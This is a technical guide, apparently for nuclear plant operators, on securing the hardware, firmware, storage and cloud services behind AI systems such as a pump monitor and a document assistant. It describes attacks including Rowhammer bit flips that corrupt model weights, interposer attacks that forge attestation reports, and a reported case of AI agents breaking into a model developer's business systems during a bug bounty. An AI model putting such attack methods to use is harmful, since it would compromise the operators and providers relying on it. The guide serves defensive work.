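The seller can put numbered seals on the box before shipping and send the numbers to the plant separately. When the box arrives, staff compare the numbers and check the tracking record for unexplained stops. A broken seal or a wrong number is a good reason to refuse the delivery. An intact seal is only modest evidence that nobody opened the box, because a skilled attacker can copy one.

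Staff then open the server's case, compare the inside with the maker's photographs and check the serial numbers against the order. A platform certificate, a signed list of the server's components that the maker issues at the factory, makes these checks more reliable. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) demonstrates the method with commercial and open-source tools that check the components against information the maker has stored in the device. According to WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, the US National Security Agency encourages buyers to require platform certificates and an automated acceptance test in their purchase contracts.

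Suppose the certificate for the pump monitor's server lists two drives, but the serial number on one of the drives doesn't match. The reseller says its warehouse replaced a faulty drive. This may well be true, but the factory did not sign for the replacement, so the plant should ask for a drive it can trace to the maker.

A platform certificate does not show whether someone has rewritten a component's firmware. Staff therefore compare the firmware with the maker's reference values, which are hashes of the genuine versions. This check can fail because a program usually has to read the version or contents through the firmware itself, and malicious firmware can return false data. Writing a fresh, signed copy over the existing firmware is often better and takes little longer, though sophisticated malware could fake the update. Reading the firmware chip directly with an external device avoids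 this problem but requires skills that few plants have.

With secure boot, each program in the startup sequence checks the digital signature of the next one and refuses to start it if the signature is invalid. However, an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, so staff have to install the maker's lists of revoked versions as well as its updates.

### How a server records its own startup

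Attestation goes further than secure boot because it gives another computer evidence of what the server has started. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers for this purpose. *Peacock* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor startup firmware, explains the method. Before the server runs a piece of startup software, it computes the software's hash and sends it to the TPM, which updates a register:

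new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Because each value depends on all earlier ones, malicious software that starts later cannot remove its own entry from the record. Returning the register to an innocent value would require finding an input that produces exactly the right hash, which is computationally infeasible.

The TPM then signs the register values, and a separate computer compares them with values from a known good start. That computer also has to check that the signing key belongs to this particular TPM. Otherwise an attacker could answer with a signed report from a healthy machine.

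### One attestation, step by step

Graphics processors need their own attestation because they run their own firmware. Nvidia offers it on data centre processors of the Hopper generation and later. Drawing on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these processors, and *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, the check for the document assistant's server would work roughly as follows:

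1. A checking program creates a random number and sends it with a request for a report. The number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.
2. The graphics processor collects 64 records, which contain hashes of its firmware, settings and other components. It signs them with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret built into the chip and from measurements of its firmware.
3. The checking program obtains a chain of five certificates. These link the attestation key to the individual processor, then to its model, and finally to Nvidia. The program checks every link and asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
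4. It verifies the signature on the report.
5. It reads the versions of the driver and the video BIOS (the card's startup firmware) from the report, and fetches Nvidia's reference values for those versions.
6. It compares the measurements with the permitted values. If one differs, the attestation fails.

Nvidia creates the reference values when it builds the driver and video BIOS, and publishes them through an online service, as Nvidia's *RIM Introduction* explains. A server on an isolated plant network cannot reach that service. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives commands for downloading the files manually, so staff can download them elsewhere and carry them in. Staff also have to bring in current lists of revoked certificates, because a check against a year-old list could accept a key that Nvidia has since revoked.

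Attestation can also raise false alarms. Some processors can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working. Nvidia warns in an advisory that older drivers do not recognise this repair, so attestation fails even though nobody has tampered with the card. The plant should keep the server out of service until someone has found the cause, but it does not need to assume an attack.

#### What the attestation leaves out

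The six steps cover the graphics processor's firmware and driver, but not the main processor's startup firmware, the management controller, the drives, or the document assistant's weights and programs. The plant needs a TPM report for the startup software and a hash check for the weights.

Other parts may have their own attestation. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, lists Nvidia reference values for network cards and switches as well as graphics processors. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the values for network cards include only measurements that affect the device's security, so the plant has to trust Nvidia's judgement of which measurements those are.

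*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes startup firmware that authenticates every device on the server's internal expansion slots and USB ports, and each device authenticates the firmware in return. So far this is a prototype on an emulated computer, and a plant cannot order it as a standard feature.

Attestation also provides little evidence about physical circuits. If someone altered a chip during manufacture but left its firmware and keys alone, the report would probably look normal. A report from this morning also cannot show what an attacker has done to the server's memory since then. The plant can use the same procedure for rented machines, where it matters more because staff cannot open the case.

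### Flaws in management controllers

The management controller is a small computer inside the server with its own processor, firmware and often network port. Administrators can use it from another building to restart a crashed server or reinstall its software, and so can an intruder who takes over the controller.

Attackers have exploited at least one such flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which server makers build into their products. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum, and notes that an attacker does not have to log in. A simple web request can be enough to create an administrator account, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*.

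The security company Eclypsium found the flaw and disclosed it on 11 March 2025, together with code that demonstrated the attack. On 25 June CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, apparently the first management controller flaw on that list. CISA did not say who had used the flaw or against whom, so the listing is evidence of real attacks, but not of attacks on nuclear plants or AI systems.

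*CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists the affected versions as 12 up to, but not including, 12.7, and 13 up to 13.5. A server that was up to date when it left the factory in 2024 could contain one of them. The plant should therefore check the management controller's version on delivery and again before installing a spare from the warehouse.

The simplest protection is to leave the controller's network socket unconnected. If staff need remote control, they can connect the controller to a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. Neither measure stops an intruder who already controls the server's operating system, because the server is connected internally to the controller.

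Malicious firmware in a management controller can also survive a change of owner. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated this on rented cloud servers, where an implant left by one customer was still there for the next. A plant that buys a refurbished server, or gets one back from repair, faces the same risk. Erasing the drives would not remove the implant, so staff should also rewrite the controller's firmware.

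### Memory errors in graphics processors

A program can sometimes change data it has no permission to write. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly and rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips between 0 and 1. This attack is called Rowhammer, and researchers have known for over a decade that it works on ordinary computer memory.

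In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They attacked four sections of the memory on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, for about 30 hours each and flipped eight bits in total. Their program then caused another user's image recognition model to be stored in the vulnerable memory and flipped one bit in the model's weights.

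Two of the four bit flips tested in this way ruined all five models, cutting their average accuracy from 71 percent to below 0.1 percent. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with an exponent. The damaging flips changed the exponent's highest bit, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and far outweighs the others in the calculation. The other two flips had almost no effect because they changed a different part of the number.

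In this attack, the attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, and the card's error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the card repair a single flipped bit in a small block of data. The researchers and Nvidia both recommended switching it on as a defence, though the researchers found that this slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent.

A year later, that defence no longer looked sufficient. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, worked out when the memory's built-in protection acts and timed their attack around it. They also accessed the rows next to the target far more often than the decoy rows that distract the protection. The table compares the two attacks:

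| | GPUHammer | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cards with flipped bits | A6000 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 |
| Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | About 16 | 72,000 to 377,000 |
| Result with error correction on | Not tested | About one crash an hour on the A6000; full control of the server |
| Cards tested without success | A100, RTX 3080 | Cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory, newer GDDR6 cards |

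With so many bit flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same small block. Error correction can detect two flips but cannot repair them, and it can misread three flips as one and change the wrong bit. The card also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after a double flip before it shut down, and the attack program used this time to read the corrupted data and take control of the server. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

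Nvidia says that error correction needs further layers of protection around it, according to OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium. The company recommends memory isolation, which limits the parts of the server's main memory that a graphics card can access. It also advises monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and using data centre products where security matters more. Memory isolation blocks the double-flip attack that Lin and colleagues demonstrated, but they also found one triple flip on the A6000 that gave them control with isolation switched on. Triple flips seem to be rare, so Nvidia's advice would make the attack much harder but not impossible.

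To use Rowhammer against the document assistant, an attacker must already be running a program on the card. No one else shares the plant's server, so the most likely route is a malicious software library. Intake checks therefore also defend against Rowhammer. The plant can also choose a data centre card with HBM memory. Neither attack worked on such cards, although neither study proves that they are immune.

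A flipped bit changes the weights only in memory, so checking the hash of the weights file would not reveal it. The plant can instead ask the model a few questions with known answers every hour and check its responses. This would quickly reveal the kind of collapse in accuracy that GPUHammer caused. A subtler change could leave the test answers unchanged, but reloading the model from its checked file would remove it.

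Staff should also investigate when a card fails repeatedly. In the A6000 experiment, the card reported itself as defective and eligible for replacement after 18 hours of attack. A technician who only returned it under warranty would miss the cause, and the replacement would fail in the same way.

### Searching chips for altered circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. The best evidence on finding one comes from Puschner, Moos and colleagues, who had four finished chips and their original design files. They could not alter the chips, so one team made ten small changes to each design file. A second team, which did not know what had changed or where, then looked for differences between each chip and its design file.

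The second team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and had software compare each logic cell with the design. Logic cells are the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip. The results are from the researchers' slides, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, and "nm" refers to the manufacturing generation, with smaller numbers for newer ones:

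| Chip | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner says the results "give cause for cautious optimism". Dust caused some of the false alarms, and the university expects better results from a clean room and a specialised microscope.

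This method would be hard for a plant to use. The researchers have not published a price, but imaging time gives some idea of the cost. The 28 nm chip measured about 1 square millimetre, while a large graphics processor measures about 800. At the same speed, one microscope would need 3.4 years to photograph the graphics processor, and the circuits of a modern processor are much finer. The plant would also need the design files, which chip makers are unlikely to hand over.

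The examination destroys the chip, so a laboratory can check only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a malicious factory could alter just part of a batch. If 5 chips in a batch of 100 contain a Trojan and the laboratory examines 3, it has only a 14 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with better software and found all the changes, including the three that the first team had missed. But they also discovered pairs of cells that look the same in the images and do opposite things. They swapped two such cells in a design for a small processor, which then gave every program the highest privileges. They tested this backdoor only in simulation.

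Chip designers can defend themselves by not using the look-alike cells. Avoiding them increased the area of the 28 nm design by only 0.013 percent. A plant operator cannot make that choice for a chip it buys, so it has to limit what a faulty or malicious processor could do.

### Allegations of factory implants

None of these studies shows that a factory has secretly altered server hardware. The best-known allegation came in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had placed tiny spy chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. The magazine reported that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

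Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested samples of its current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the allegedly altered boards.

Some later publications nevertheless treat the matter as settled. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the US think tank New America, lists it as a supply chain attack involving actors in China. The public evidence doesn't justify that certainty. Such an implant is technically possible, and a plant can reasonably include it in its risk assessment, but known firmware attacks deserve attention first.

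### Storage

A drive contains a small computer, its controller, which determines where data is stored and what the drive returns to the server. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described malware, from a group it called Equation, that could rewrite the firmware of drives from about a dozen makers. The malware could survive even if the owner erased the drive and reinstalled the operating system.

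Malicious drive firmware could in principle return the genuine weights file when staff check its hash and a different file when the model starts. To prevent this, the loading program should read the file into memory once at every start, check that copy's hash, and run the model from the same copy. The check takes a moment for the pump monitor's small file and perhaps a few minutes for a large language model.

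Encrypting data on the server before it reaches the drive also helps, since the drive then never holds readable drawings or weights. This protection requires keeping the key off that drive. Encryption built into the drive is more convenient, but it depends on the drive's firmware.

Larger plants may keep weights and plant data in a separate storage system, which has its own firmware and administrators. The official record of CVE-2024-54085 lists some NetApp storage systems, so the flaw was not limited to ordinary servers. The plant's limits on write access should also apply to the storage system, with separate accounts for the weights and the vibration readings. If one account can change both, an intruder who gets its password can alter the model and the data that might reveal the alteration.

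#### Backups an intruder cannot alter

An intruder with administrator rights can delete or alter any backup that administrators can change. At least one copy should therefore be kept on a disconnected medium or on a system that blocks all changes to it until a fixed date. The administrators of the main storage system should not be able to make that date earlier.

How long the plant keeps its backups matters as much as where it keeps them. If someone alters the pump monitor's archive in January and staff notice in July, a plant that keeps backups for 90 days will have only altered copies. Keeping one copy a month for two years would preserve an unaltered version, at almost no cost because vibration readings take up so little space.

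Staff should also back up the server's settings, its approved firmware and the hashes of all important files. Before restoring, they check the backup against hashes stored elsewhere. A practice restoration once a year shows whether the backup works and how long the plant would be without the monitor.

#### Spare parts, repairs and disposal

Spare parts can spend years in a warehouse while researchers find flaws in their firmware. The plant should keep them locked up, record them by serial number, and update their firmware before use. It should also buy enough spares while the maker still sells them. Otherwise it may have to buy from an unknown dealer ten years later, when counterfeits are more likely and genuine parts are harder to recognise.

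Failed drives need particular care because staff often can't erase them. Even on a working solid-state drive, overwriting every file may leave old copies in areas that the operating system can't reach. The drive's own erase command is better, but it depends on the firmware. If the plant has encrypted the drive from the first day, staff can make the data unreadable by destroying the key.

Physical destruction on site is the safest choice for drives that have held the document assistant's drawings. For a fee, some server makers let customers keep failed drives that are under warranty. Before a whole server leaves for repair, staff remove the drives and delete the passwords and network settings in its management controller.

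### The pump monitor's server

The plant can buy a standard server itself and install the package from its internal store, rather than accept a preloaded server from the vendor. The hardware then doesn't pass through the vendor's workshop or courier. If the vendor insists on supplying the server, staff can rewrite its firmware, erase the drives and reinstall everything.

The plant can do most of the useful checks without specialists:

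| Check on the server | Who can do it | What it could reveal or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Seals, serial numbers, platform certificate | Plant staff | An exchanged server or component |
| Installing the maker's signed firmware | Plant staff | Outdated versions and most firmware implants |
| Comparing the TPM report at every start | Plant staff, once an integrator has set it up | Changed startup software |
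| Hashing the weights as they load | Plant staff, with a suitable loading program | Altered model files |
| X-raying the circuit board and comparing it with another | Laboratory | Added components |
| Reading out and analysing firmware | Specialist laboratory | Hidden functions |
| Photographing a chip's circuits | Specialist laboratory with the design files | Altered logic cells, at the cost of the chip |

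Staff record the new value when the TPM report changes after an approved update. If the report changes without one, they disconnect the server and return to manual rounds until they know why it changed.

At level 3, the first four checks are probably enough, provided the fixed-limit vibration alarm does not run on the same server. A laboratory examination would cost far more than a second alarm and would prove less. If the monitor is given the ability to trip pumps and moves to level 2, the plant could pay a laboratory to analyse the firmware of one server and compare the others with it. The hard-wired interlock would still protect the plant better, even against a Trojan that no laboratory can find.

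## Using cloud and other off-site computing and storage

Plant staff cannot open the case of a computer in a cloud company's data centre, rewrite its firmware or destroy its old drives, as they could with their own server, so the plant has to trust the company for much of what it could otherwise check. In return, the plant gets computing power without buying hardware, and specialists look after the machines day and night.

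An operator can hand over more or less of the work to an outside provider. With a rented machine, the plant installs its own software on the provider's hardware. With a hosted model, the plant sends questions to a model that the provider runs. A vendor-managed appliance is located at the plant, but the vendor administers it remotely.

### Dividing the duties

Cloud companies call the division of work between provider and customer "shared responsibility". It typically looks like this:

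| Duty | Rented machine | Hosted model | Vendor-managed appliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and locks | Provider | Provider | Operator |
| Hardware and firmware | Provider | Provider | Vendor |
| Operating system and its updates | Operator | Provider | Vendor |
| Choosing and checking the model version | Operator | Mostly provider | Vendor, unless the operator has a veto |
| Staff accounts and access rights | Operator | Operator | Operator and vendor |
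| Deciding which data to send | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Backups outside the provider's control | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Working without the system | Operator | Operator | Operator |

The operator remains responsible for the plant's safety in every case. CISA and its partners advise operators to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator, much as they would for a cloud system. They also want cloud providers to document their security obligations for AI as well as their usual ones. Otherwise, for example, a provider may expect its customers to check the documents they send for hidden instructions, while the customers expect the provider's model to resist such instructions.

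The vendor's remote login to an on-site appliance is a way into the plant network. Operators can easily overlook this because having the appliance in the building makes them feel in control of it. The agencies recommend routing such connections through the plant's existing guarded entry point, such as a jump host, which is an intermediate computer that plant staff can monitor and switch off.

Renting hardware also adds a risk from other customers, who could run a Rowhammer attack on a shared graphics card. A plant that rents graphics processors should ask for cards that nobody else uses at the same time.

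### One question's journey to a hosted model

Suppose a technician asks the document assistant how to isolate a leaking valve on cooling-water pump 3. The document index is on a plant server, but the language model runs on an outside provider's servers.

1. The plant server finds the relevant procedure and attaches several passages from it to the question.
2. The plant's internet gateway encrypts the package, or passes on an encrypted connection, and records that it left.
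3. Internet carriers transport it to the assistant's vendor. A company that filters out attack traffic may stand in front of the vendor and decrypt the package there.
4. The vendor's software adds its own instructions and forwards everything to the model's developer.
5. The developer runs the model on machines that it rents from a cloud company. It may keep a log for billing, fault-finding or detecting misuse.
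6. The answer returns by the same route.

| Organisation | Can it read the text? | Can it keep it? | Can it change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, and any contractor that inspects its traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet carriers | No, only addresses, times and sizes | Only that information | No, but they can delay or block it |
| Traffic-filtering company | Yes, if it decrypts the connection | Yes | Yes |
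| Assistant's vendor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company | Technically yes, unless the hardware prevents it | Technically yes | Technically yes |
| Contractors for logging and support | Whatever the others pass on | Yes | Usually not |

Providers often advertise that they encrypt data "in transit and at rest". This protects the data from network carriers and anyone who steals a disk, but not from the companies whose servers decrypt the connection.

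The passages attached to each question leak more information than the question itself. If 800 users each ask two questions a day over 250 working days, the plant sends out about 400,000 sets of passages a year. A host that kept them all could probably reconstruct many of the procedures that staff use most.

Technicians can protect themselves against a changed answer by opening the official procedure on the plant's own system. The plant can only limit copying of its data by using fewer intermediaries, for example by contracting directly with the model's developer, or by sending less data.

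### Pushing data out without a way back in

Many cloud monitoring services log in to a customer's database and fetch the readings. This gives the provider an account inside the plant, which anyone who breaks into the provider can also use. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the OT network instead, which makes such an account unnecessary. For the pump monitor, a plant program copies the readings to a server between the OT and office networks, and a second program sends them to the provider.

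An ordinary network connection carries replies, and a malicious reply might exploit a flaw in the sending program. A data diode physically blocks replies. One common design has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and a light sensor on the other, with nothing that could send light back.

The sender therefore gets no confirmation that a message arrived. Twelve pumps that each send one message a minute produce 17,280 a day, and if one in 1,000 is lost, about 17 a day never reach the provider. If the plant sends each message twice, some minutes apart, and the losses are independent, both copies are lost for only about one message every two months. Numbering the messages lets the provider detect missing ones.

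Alerts cannot return through the diode, so they need another path, such as a web page that maintenance staff open on the office network. An intruder at the provider could still show staff a false alert or hide a real one, but could not use the diode to reach a controller. New model weights also need another route, through the plant's normal intake checks.

The diode does not protect confidentiality, because everything that passes through it reaches the provider. It is also unsuitable for the document assistant, which needs an answer back for every question.

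### Removing sensitive fields

The pump monitor's provider needs the pump's vibration, temperature, type and speed, but not its location or the names of the plant and technician. The plant can replace the location and names with codes and keep the list of what the codes stand for to itself.

The remaining data can still reveal when pumps start and stop. Sending the readings a few hours late makes them less useful to someone who wants to know the plant's present condition, and does little harm if bearing wear develops over weeks. That delay would be too long for a fault that develops in minutes, which the fixed-limit alarm on site should detect.

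A hosted model's answers can also reveal enough to copy it. El-Khatib and Madani cite research in which attackers built a working copy of a model by querying it repeatedly. With a copy of the pump monitor, an attacker could privately test false readings until one hid a fault. The provider can make copying harder by limiting the number of queries.

Removing fields works much less well for the document assistant. Software can replace "cooling-water pump 3" with "pump A" and restore the name in the answer. But the plant wants to hide the connections in its drawings, and a drawing without them is useless to the technician.

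### Who holds the encryption keys

The plant can encrypt files before uploading them to off-site storage and keep the key on its own premises. The provider then cannot read the files, though it can still lose, delete or withhold them. This arrangement suits backups well. The plant needs a second copy of the key in another building, because it cannot decrypt the backup without the key.

Cloud companies also offer "customer-managed" encryption keys, which often means that the customer controls a key stored in the provider's key service. This lets the plant withdraw access later and limits what a careless administrator can do. But the provider's systems still use the key whenever they decrypt a file, and withdrawing it does not delete copies that someone has already made.

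Neither arrangement hides data from a hosted model, which normally has to work on readable text. Protecting data during computation takes special hardware.

### How confidential computing works

A processor has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it, and whoever controls the software that manages the machine can usually read it then. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts one customer's part of the memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The provider's software can start or stop the customer's program but can read only encrypted data. Intel calls its version for whole virtual machines TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Recent Nvidia data centre processors can work with both, so the method can also protect a large language model.

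The customer verifies the arrangement with attestation, as it would on its own server, but has to add some steps:

1. The plant works out the hash of the exact software that should be running.
2. Its checking program sends a random number and receives signed reports from the main processor and the graphics processor.
3. It compares both reports with the expected values. One report must also contain the hash of an encryption key created inside the protected area.
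4. Only then does the plant send its data, or the key that unlocks them, encrypted so that only this protected area can read them.

Without the key in the third step, the provider could show a report from a protected machine but send the data to an unprotected one. The plant also has to run the check itself, because a green tick on the provider's web page is only the provider's claim that the check passed.

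The first step is hard for a hosted model, because the developer may not disclose its software. Without that disclosure, a report can confirm that a particular program is running, but not that it does not log questions. The report is more useful with a rented machine, because the plant chooses the software.

### Attacks with a device on the memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

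| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Redirected memory addresses to read protected data on Intel's SGX and defeat attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key from SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and other secret keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

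SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program. TEE.fail drew the most attention because it worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and also affected TDX.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted values for known data can recognise them later. The researchers watched the memory while the processor calculated a digital signature, and worked out the signing key from the pattern. Chip makers accept this weakness because stronger encryption would slow down very large memories.

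A stolen attestation key does more damage than one stolen file because its holder can sign a report certifying an ordinary machine as protected. The plant's check then succeeds, and the plant sends its drawings to a computer whose owner can read everything. TEE.fail showed that a forged Intel report could also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI work this way.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection, so a plant should not wait for an update. All three attacks were laboratory demonstrations, and an outsider would have to get into a guarded data centre to carry one out. The customer could also accept reports only from processors that the provider has registered as its own, which would stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a machine at home.

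Confidential computing offers little assurance against a provider that is determined to read the plant's data, or against a government that can order the provider to do so. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the software that manages the machine, which is all that the attacks require. Confidential computing is still useful against other customers, remote intruders and an administrator who cannot touch the hardware. A large cloud company would risk its whole business by reading the data, but the plant would have that commercial reason to trust it even without the special hardware.

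### The provider's own suppliers

A provider may protect its models carefully and still expose customer information through its sales or personnel software. In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, announced that its AI agents had entered internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the *Washington Post*'s account of Cathedral's draft report, relayed in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes through other companies' business software to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

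Anthropic confirmed the access but described it as narrower than Cathedral's report suggests. It said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It said the researchers then reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, with some business contacts and basic user account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same *Post* article, includes more of Anthropic's reply. The company said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day and disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix. It also said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

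The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it did and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

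Both companies have something to gain from their version, because Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review the report. According to 凤凰网, he judged that the researchers had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with outside applications, and that Anthropic could have managed its own better. Cathedral has not named the suppliers, so customers of other providers cannot tell whether their providers use the same software.

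By Anthropic's account, a plant using its models would have lost contact details and perhaps account records, which could help someone write a convincing fake support message. A plant can lose more if a technician attaches a drawing to a support request, because the drawing may end up in the kind of business software that Cathedral's agents got into. The plant should forbid such attachments and ask the provider which outside applications can read support requests and which companies can read questions to the model.

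### Location and foreign law

Who can demand the data depends on where the provider is based as well as where the data are stored. CISA and its partners warn that companies based abroad are subject to their own governments' laws and may have to follow directions that go against the customer's interests. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in another country. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that such an order would never cover French data.

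A plant should ask where the provider stores the data, where the provider and its parent company are based, and from which countries support staff can log in. If the plant holds the keys to its encrypted backups, the provider can hand over only scrambled files. With a hosted model, it is safer not to send the data.

### Losing a data centre

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are meant to take over from one another. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) has at least three zones per region, all within 100 kilometres of each other. If each zone had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing at least two of three would be about 3 in a million. That calculation doesn't apply in a war, because the same attacker can hit several zones.

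AWS confirmed that in March 2026 drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some places firefighting caused further water damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility.

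Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, reports that the Emirates lost two of their three cloud zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed. Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, whereas Chan, six weeks earlier, had called it localised and limited. The banks, payment companies and delivery platform that Christian names all serve the Gulf, so the effects seem to have been severe there and modest elsewhere.

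AWS expected a long recovery from the start, but the outlook worsened. In the first days it reported progress in the Emirates. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* gives a later estimate of several months. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirates' zones. It also could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region, where the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had recovered in other regions using backups or data they could still copy.

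Christian points out that customers were responsible for remote backups. Some customers also could not move to a working region abroad because laws required their data to stay in the country. A nuclear plant can avoid this problem more easily by keeping one complete copy in its own building and another at a second site in the same country.

Ordinary failures are far more common than drone attacks. A service with a 99.9 percent availability guarantee may still be down for almost nine hours a year, and the plant's own internet line can fail too. CISA and its partners call for a fallback to conventional automation or manual work, and they warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed for that fallback. The plant can disconnect the service for a day twice a year to check that staff can work without it. In place of the pump monitor, they would use the plant's own simple model,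 the fixed-limit alarm and the handheld meter. In place of the document assistant, a keyword search of the official document system is enough.

### When the two example systems may run off site

| System | Off site? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pump monitor that only advises | Yes | One-way data flow, coded names, a separate alarm and a copy of the readings on site |
| Pump monitor that trips pumps | No | Its vendor may train the model off site |
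| Document assistant for published rules and general manuals | Yes | Staff work from the official document, and keyword search remains available |
| Document assistant for plant procedures and drawings | No | Encrypted backups may leave the site if the plant holds the keys |

The advisory monitor can run off site because the plant can tolerate losing the connection for a day and letting the provider see old vibration readings. It should run on site if the provider requires an account in the OT network. It should also run on site if the plant has stopped its manual rounds and has no other alarm, because an intruder at the provider could then hide a failing pump.

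The version that trips pumps has to stay in the plant because a command from the cloud would need an inward connection, which the IAEA's example requirements for level 2 rule out. If it ran in the cloud, it would also stop working whenever the internet connection failed.

The choice is less clear for the document assistant, but a plant has little reason to run it off-site, because drawings stay sensitive for decades and the plant can buy a product that runs on its own server. A plant with few sensitive documents could still argue for a rented machine with confidential computing, on the grounds that remote intruders are a likelier threat than the cloud company's technicians. If the plant also offers staff a hosted assistant for general manuals, the two should look different on the screen, or someone will eventually paste a plant procedure into the hosted one.

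## Contract terms, legal duties and acceptance tests

A vendor does not have to hand over hashes, accept an audit or deliver a monitor that works offline unless a contract or law requires it. The plant therefore has to turn its grading of the application into written demands before it asks for bids. Each demand also needs a test, because nobody can show that a vendor has broken a clause such as "the system shall be secure".

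### From grade to demand

The IAEA's supply chain publication starts from general requirements for all purchases and adds more as the possible impact of a compromise rises. Apart from the number of supplier tiers to control, the main additions are:

| Impact | What the plant could demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any | A security policy, audits with results for the plant, a way for each side to report vulnerabilities to the other | Document assistant |
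| Moderate | Secure development environment, version control, secure storage and transport, agreement on who removes unneeded software | Pump monitor that advises |
| High | Dedicated support during an attack, compliance with strict network rules, a stated limit on how long the item may be out of service | Pump monitor that trips pumps |
| Severe | Removal of unneeded software at every relevant supplier before delivery, no risk left above the acceptable level | Neither system |

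The buyer still has to define most of these terms. "Dedicated support", for example, could mean a named engineer who answers within an hour at any time of day. Since the IAEA's example rules for level 2 forbid remote maintenance, that engineer would have to advise by telephone or travel to the plant.

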